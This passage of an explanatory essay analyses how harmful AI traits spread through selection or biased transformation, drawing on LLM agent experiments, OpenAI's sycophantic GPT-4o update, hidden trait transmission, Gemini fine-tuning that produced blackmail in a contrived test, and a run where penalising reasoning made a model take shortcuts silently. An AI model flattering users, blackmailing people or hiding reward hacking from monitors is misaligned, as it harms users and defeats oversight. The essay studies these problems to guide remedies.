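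Comparison with the neutral runs also changes the apparent size of selection's effects. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the accuracy market but ended only 27 points above the neutral runs, so about half of the rise might have happened without selection. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points and ended 57 points below the neutral runs, where it had risen by 29. This suggests that selection had about twice the effect that the fall alone would indicate.

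This subtraction is only approximate. The accuracy market produced about 19 replacement prompts per run on average, compared with 48 in the neutral runs. Because the neutral runs involved more rewriting, they may overstate how much rewriting contributed to the rise in the accuracy market. The comparison is fairer for the token market, which replaced agents at almost the same rate as the neutral runs.

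### What the neutral runs leave open

The rise from 38% to 67% in the neutral runs was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that rewriting had no bias. The p-value was 0.039, below the usual 5% threshold, before Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the risk of false positives from running 12 tests. The correction raised the p-value to 0.117. The test statistic implies that accuracy rose in at least seven of the ten runs.

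With only ten neutral runs, this test could easily miss a real bias. The best estimate is still that accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, and token use rose with it. One plausible reason is that Claude tended to add detail when rewriting the short original prompt, and more detailed prompts led agents to show more of their working. Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some bias, so they compared the markets with the neutral runs instead of assuming that nothing would change without selection.

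The control is also limited because rewriting may affect different prompts differently, and the neutral runs show its effect only on the prompts that occurred in them. By the end, prompts in the token market included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Although Claude seems to have made the original prompt more elaborate, it might make a terse prompt even terser. If so, selection would have started the change and biased transformation would have helped to complete it.

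The comparison therefore shows that accuracy would not have collapsed without selection, but it does not show that selection caused the whole fall. Measuring the two contributions within the token market would require comparing each new agent with its parent. Pilgrim and colleagues recorded every prompt's parent and published their data, so someone could apply the Price equation to the whole experiment.

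They used these records to trace each final population back to the 20 prompts with which its run began.

| | Original prompts with descendants in the last round | Share descended from the most successful one |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral runs | 6.7 | 32% |

In eight of the ten token-market runs, but none of the neutral runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single original prompt. This difference supports selection, because rewriting changes what a prompt contains but not how many descendants it has. Drift also had an effect, since luck alone eliminated about two-thirds of the original prompts in the neutral runs.

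The lineages alone do not prove that the winning prompts were better, because copying only the five most profitable agents would reduce the number of lineages even if profits were pure luck. The change in behaviour is the evidence that they were better. Agents in the token market came to use far fewer tokens than those in the neutral runs, as one would expect if prompts that led agents to use fewer tokens survived.

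### A game without a neutral control

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an earlier experiment in which selection and biased transformation are harder to separate. Twelve agents played a game in which each could give some of its resources to another, and the recipient received twice what the donor gave. The group did best if every agent gave generously, but each agent could gain by keeping its resources. Donors could see a recipient's recent behavior, so they could refuse to give to selfish agents.

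After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources went on to the next generation, and six new agents replaced the others. Each new agent saw the survivors' strategies and scores, and had to modify those strategies to create its own. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment for ten generations, five times for each of three models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose average resources improved over the generations. In its best run, the average share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation, while in GPT-4o's best run it fell by 1.65% per generation. Cooperation developed in the three Claude runs where agents gave away at least 50% on average in the first generation, but not in the two where they gave 44% and 47%.

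Selection could explain the difference between the models. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out. For GPT-4o, this happened in two generations. Claude would show this pattern more often if its agents were better at refusing to help selfish ones.

But Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude may have tended to make strategies more generous whenever it rewrote them, in which case generosity could have risen even if the survivors had been a random half of the population. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out, and suggest comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

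A neutral control like the one in the simulated market would also help. The researchers would choose the survivors at random and leave the rest of the game unchanged. They would still have to tell new agents, falsely, that the survivors were the best performers, because changing the description could change how new agents modify the advice.

The agents also knew much more than those in the market. They knew that their goal was to maximise their resources and that the best half would survive. A new agent could therefore reason about which strategies worked and improve on them, which is closer to guided variation than to random error. It might also have recognised the setup as a well-known experiment. In tests for *The PIMMUR Principles*, six more recent models identified the purpose of a simulation from its instructions in 65.2% of cases.

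### How closely these populations resemble commercial AI

Vallinder and Hughes present their game as an idealised model of how companies release new versions of AI models. A new generation could represent users replacing an unsuccessful assistant, or a provider changing its prompts or underlying model. Pilgrim and colleagues have a similar process in mind, in which businesses try different prompts, drop those that do badly and copy those that do well.

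The market resembles this second process most closely. Companies pay for the tokens they use and can copy a successful prompt in minutes. But bankruptcy after a few bad rounds is much harsher than most real competition, and customers who check an assistant's answers would probably abandon one that is right only 10% of the time. The collapse in accuracy is more plausible where nobody checks. Pilgrim and colleagues used a pilot study to adjust the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. They offer the experiment as a demonstration that such evolution can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

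The experiment with 20 prompts is less like the development of new models. A developer may have only a few candidates for its next release, so selection has less variation to act on than it does among 20 prompts. Models also inherit traits through training rather than through a rewritten paragraph. Guo and colleagues' experiment is closer in this respect, but each of their models learned only from its predecessor's output. Developers can keep old human text and add new text, and earlier studies that Guo and colleagues cite found that accumulating data this way protects against collapse.

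Real populations also contain a wider mix of models. In both the game and the market, all the agents in a run used the same model, so any bias in how that model rewrites text affected every lineage. If several companies' models rewrote one another's prompts, their biases might partly cancel out, or the outcome might depend on which model did most of the rewriting. Perez and colleagues found that different models can push text length in opposite directions.

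Commercial development also differs from the market experiment because engineers usually know what they want from a new version and edit it accordingly. The model that rewrote prompts in the market had no information about which traits succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes's game is more realistic because new agents had information about the goal and about which strategies had scored well. But this also makes the game harder to interpret, since that information can affect both which strategies survive and how new agents alter them. Pilgrim and colleagues kept their market simple for this reason, and argue that a more realistic one might have been less informative.

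## Whether the distinction guides action against harmful AI traits

If the company decides that flattery is harming its users, it can stop rewarding flattery, or it can change whatever turns correcting prompts into flattering ones. Selection depends on which assistants people rate highly, buy or copy, so countering it means changing those choices. To counter biased transformation, which depends on the learner, the material it learns from and the step at which a trait passes on, the company can use a different rewording model, a different instruction or different training data.

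A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can have no effect. Suppose 56% of the assistants flatter. If ratings caused the rise and the company replaces only its rewording model, the share will still climb to 74% and then 87% over the next two rounds, as it would have without the change. If the cause was a rewording model that converts 20% of correcting prompts in every round, and the company only stops using ratings, the share will still climb to 65% and then 72%.

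Experiments on AI systems support the idea that changing the basis of selection can change a trait. Pilgrim and colleagues made accuracy rise or fall in a simulated market by changing what agents paid for. But selection can also produce a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly favor. Soubki and colleagues produced deference to wrong hints by rewarding only correct answers. So a company that finds no explicit preference for flattery in its reward has not ruled out selection as a cause of flattery.

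### Removing a trait once

Suppose the company deletes every flattering prompt but changes nothing else. Under selection alone, with exact copying, there are no flattering prompts until someone writes a new one or brings one in. With 20% conversion, the share of flattering prompts rises to 20% in the next round, then 36%, then 49%.

Complete removal is hard to achieve, because a test will miss some flattering prompts. If the company gets the share down to 1%, flattery returns under either process, but at different speeds:

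| Rounds after the cut | Selection (relative success 2.25) | Transformation (20% conversion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 21% |
| 2 | 5% | 37% |
| 3 | 10% | 49% |
| 4 | 21% | 59% |
| 5 | 37% | 68% |
| 6 | 57% | 74% |

Flattery returns to half the population in about six rounds under selection and about three under transformation. The two processes differ most clearly right after the cut, when the company would expect a sample of 50 assistants from the next round to include about one flatterer under selection and about ten under transformation.

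A more thorough cut helps only under selection. Each further tenfold reduction delays the flattering prompts' return to half the population by almost three rounds, because selection has to multiply whatever is left. Under transformation, a cut to 0.1% gains practically nothing over a cut to 1%, since nearly all the new flattering prompts are reworded correcting prompts. A company that expects selection should therefore spend more on finding the last few flattering prompts, and one that expects transformation should spend the money on the rewording model.

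### Ending the cause does not undo the effect

Suppose the company stops using ratings when 56% of its assistants flatter. Flattery then loses its selective advantage, and each flattering assistant leaves as many successors as each correcting one, so the share stays at 56%. To lower it, the company has to put flattering assistants at a disadvantage. If each left 0.44 successors for every one left by a correcting assistant, their share would fall back to 10% in three rounds, as quickly as it rose.

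The same is true of transformation. A neutral rewording model would also leave the share at 56%, and only a model that turns flattering prompts into correcting ones would lower it. If it converted 20% of them each time, the share would fall to 45%, then 36%, then 29%. A company that corrects the cause and then sees no change in the share might conclude that its remedy failed, but a neutral model can only hold the share steady. The company still has to remove the flattering prompts that have already accumulated.

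### Screening every round

A company can also test every new prompt and reject the flattering ones. Suppose the test rejects 80% of flattering prompts and no correcting ones. Suppose also that the company replaces each rejected prompt with another from the same process until it has a full set of assistants.

Under selection, the screen reduces the relative success of flattering prompts from 2.25 to 0.45. Their share falls from 56% to 36%, then 20%, then 10%, and keeps falling towards zero. Under transformation with 20% conversion, their share falls to 27%, then 12%, then 8%, but settles at about 6% because the rewording model keeps producing new flattering prompts and the screen misses a fifth of them. If the company then drops the screen, the share rises to 25% in one round.

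The screen works faster at first in the transformation case, so early success doesn't show that selection caused the problem. A company can also use selection to counter transformation, since rejecting bad prompts is a form of selection and can limit the effect of a biased rewording model. But how good the screen must be depends on the process. A screen that catches half of the flattering prompts would hold their share at 25% under transformation, but under selection it would only slow their rise, because flattering prompts would still leave 1.125 successors for every one that a correcting prompt leaves.

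### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates first on example answers written by people or existing models, then through reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

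If the model's possible answers are the population, this is selection, and the matching remedy is to change the reward. OpenAI then selected again when it decided whether to release the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, so users' approval favoured agreeable behaviour both in training and in the decision to launch.

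OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt on the Sunday after the release and restoring the previous version over the next two days. Restoring an older version works whatever caused the change, so it provides no evidence about the cause. Dropping the thumbs-up signal from later training would have revealed more about the cause but helped users less at the time. The updated model would probably have kept its habits unless OpenAI trained against them or started again from an earlier version.

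It is unclear which change contributed most to the harm. The update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reports that each change looked beneficial on its own. If the newer text was more agreeable, it could have made the model more agreeable without any change in the reward. OpenAI could test this by training the update several times, leaving out a different change each time. Some of these runs should leave out pairs of changes, because OpenAI suspects that the changes acted in combination. Its account does not include such a comparison.

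The longer-term remedies cover both possibilities. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, announced plans to refine the company's training techniques and system prompts. The company later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Those tests can stop the release of a sycophantic version regardless of how it became sycophantic, but they do not make the next candidate less sycophantic.

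### Traits that pass through a filter

Developers who train one model on another's output can filter out the examples that show an unwanted trait. This is selection among training texts, and it works only if the remaining texts do not pass on the trait in some other way.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises a paper in *Nature* by Alex Cloud and colleagues that found such a route. The researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to have a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it generate only numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. When prompted, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. In another test, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that behaved harmfully also produced harmful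 answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Although the trait spread despite selection against it, the experiment is better evidence of copying through a channel that the filter did not cover than of biased transformation. A biased learner would tend towards the same animal whichever teacher it had, but this student acquired whatever preference its teacher had. The remedy is therefore to close the channel. Using a different model as the teacher might do this, because the effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

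Later researchers found other ways to close it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The "rank" determines how many weights are added. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

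The effect also depended on the system prompt. When a teacher liked wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned them rose from 9% to 50% at the best rank if the student had the same system prompt in training and testing, but it was 13% if the test had no system prompt. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, and found none in Llama 3.1. They could not check whether the same explanation holds for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. If the explanation holds, developers could prevent this kind of transmission by changing the training method, without having to find the signal in the numbers.

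Filters can also fail when the training texts are ordinary answers. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The production and SFT-only versions scored similarly on a range of safety tests, so reinforcement learning seems to have added little to most of these traits. Changing the reward would therefore be a less promising remedy for Gemini than it was for GPT-4o. Google DeepMind does not extend this finding to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

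Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes experiments that varied the example answers used in training. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. When they used the same prompts with answers from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, neither trait persisted.

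They then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on the model's confusion about the year, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed the confusion. The results were the same for blackmail when they tested the 540 prompts on which either model played a role.

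This result resembles the removal test. The researchers removed the most obvious examples of a trait, and the model acquired it anyway from the examples that remained. A developer who assumed that fine-tuning copies each behaviour from its own examples would have expected the filter to work. Replacing the answers worked because it gave the model examples of a different behaviour in the same situations.

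Google DeepMind has not established how the trait survives the filter. Some of the remaining answers may show it too mildly to detect, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is supposed to be and fill in that assistant's other traits. The second explanation would clearly be biased transformation, because the model would be reconstructing a trait that its examples did not show. Hidden signals of the kind Cloud and colleagues found are less likely, since the teacher and the student started from different weights.

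A third trait followed a different pattern. Gemini expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. This became less intense when the researchers changed the training prompts, but it hardly depended on which model had written the answers. So a remedy that removes one trait may fail against another in the same model, even though both came through the same stage of training. The advice to "change the transmission step" is too general to act on until someone finds which part of that step matters.

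### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the model's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

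If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, the model would have taken 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. It would have not mentioned about 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the 126, so the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in terminology is much larger, which suggests that the model also wrote less about many of the shortcuts it still mentioned, or described them in milder words.

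Selection explains the result well if we treat the model's possible attempts at a task, each with its reasoning and solution, as the population. Both open and silent shortcuts could still earn the reward for the solution, but only open ones risked the penalty. Over the whole run, the odds that a shortcut was silent rose by a factor of 4.5, so silent shortcuts had 4.5 times the relative success of open ones. The penalty acted on a sign of the trait, which favoured the variant without that sign. A penalty on the shortcut itself would have reduced the success of both variants.

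There is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, since mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model may have learned only to leave out certain words on these tasks, or it may have acquired a general habit of not mentioning what it expects a grader to dislike. The Price equation cannot separate these possibilities because, as with sycophantic answers, counting attempts as the population makes the transmission term zero by construction. Researchers could instead test the model on new tasks with misbehaviour that the penalty never covered. If the model hid that too, later models trained on its output might acquire the habit, and removing the penalty would not be enough to stop the habit from spreading.

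Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That conclusion does not require a theory of attraction. Thinking about selection still helps developers predict the problem, because it prompts them to ask which other variants will do better once they penalise the one they can see.

### Acting on the cause instead of the label

The distinction may matter less than these cases suggest if a single cause drives both selection and transformation. Mesoudi treats psychological mechanisms and cultural dynamics as different levels of analysis, and thinks it is generally desirable to explain patterns of social learning by their underlying mechanisms. A preference for agreement, for example, might guide people's choices and also bias a rewording model trained on those choices. On this view, a company should find and correct the cause, whether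 it worked through selection or transformation.

This advice is sound where it can be followed, but the two effects of a cause can end at different times. Suppose the company persuades its raters to stop favouring agreement when 36% of its assistants flatter. Selection for flattery ends at once, but the rewording model learned from the old ratings and keeps its bias until someone retrains it. If it turns 10% of correcting prompts into flattering ones each round, the share of flatterers will still rise to 42%, 48% and 53% over the next three rounds. Even after removing the right cause, the company would need to know that the cause had left a bias in the rewording model.

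Some causes are also beyond a developer's control. OpenAI cannot stop people from sometimes preferring agreeable answers, but it can change how much weight their ratings carry, which example answers it uses and which versions it releases. These are separate interventions in selection and transmission, so a developer who cannot remove the cause has to choose among them.

Another objection is that an intervention can work before anyone knows how much each process contributed. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o without settling that question, and waiting for an answer would have been irresponsible while the newer version was encouraging people's impulsive decisions. Experiments to estimate each contribution also take time and money, so a company with a cheap remedy may reasonably try it first.

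### What a trial reveals about the split

A trial that changes only one process also provides evidence about the split, as the one-round interventions described earlier do. When the Google DeepMind researchers replaced Gemini's answers and kept the prompts, they tested a remedy and also learned that the answers were responsible for two of the three traits. The objection is right that people can act without knowing the split, but the split may still matter to what they do next.

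Not every successful trial is informative in this way. Restoring an old version bypasses both processes. Changing the reward, the data and the system prompt together may remove a trait, but it won't show which change was necessary. Screening can also reduce a trait that transformation produces. The evidence for transformation is then that the trait settles at a low level instead of disappearing, or returns quickly after the screening stops.

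When a trait is doing serious harm, it is sensible to restore a safe version and apply every plausible remedy at once. Engineers can work out afterwards how much attraction and selection each contributed, by withdrawing one remedy at a time on copies that users never interact with. This is worth the expense mainly when the company will keep producing new models or prompts by the same process, because the relative contributions determine whether the successors of a version without the trait will also lack it. How the trait arose hardly matters for a model that nobody will copy or retrain.

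Distinguishing attraction from selection narrows the search for a harmful trait's cause to how the trait passes on or to what people choose. To choose a remedy, engineers must then find the particular reward, instruction or set of answers involved. The Gemini experiments show how much of the work remains at that point.

### Selection for selfish AI

The same issue affects a dispute about AI in general. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems which compete and vary will undergo natural selection, which typically favours selfish ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts any trait that expands AIs' influence at humans' expense as selfish, so a selfish AI need not be malicious. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich replied that AI development resembles the domestication of animals more than evolution in the wild,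 because intelligent people direct it and can select for docility. Boudry accepts, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that Darwinian selection can produce selfish software as well as selfish organisms. Both sides therefore concentrate on who or what does the selecting, but if biased transformation is strong, that question settles less than either side supposes. Competition might fail to make AIs selfish if each round of training made them more cooperative again. Careful selection for docility might also fail if training kept turning docile systems into selfish ones. With the figures used above, a screen that rejected 80% of selfish systems would still leave about 6% of the population selfish for as long as training converted a fifth of the others. Hendrycks proposes designing AIs' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage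 cooperation. Strong transformation would make the first of these more important, because it acts on what training produces and not only on which systems succeed. We cannot tell from either side's argument which way training would change AIs, so developers would have to measure that for each way of producing new systems.
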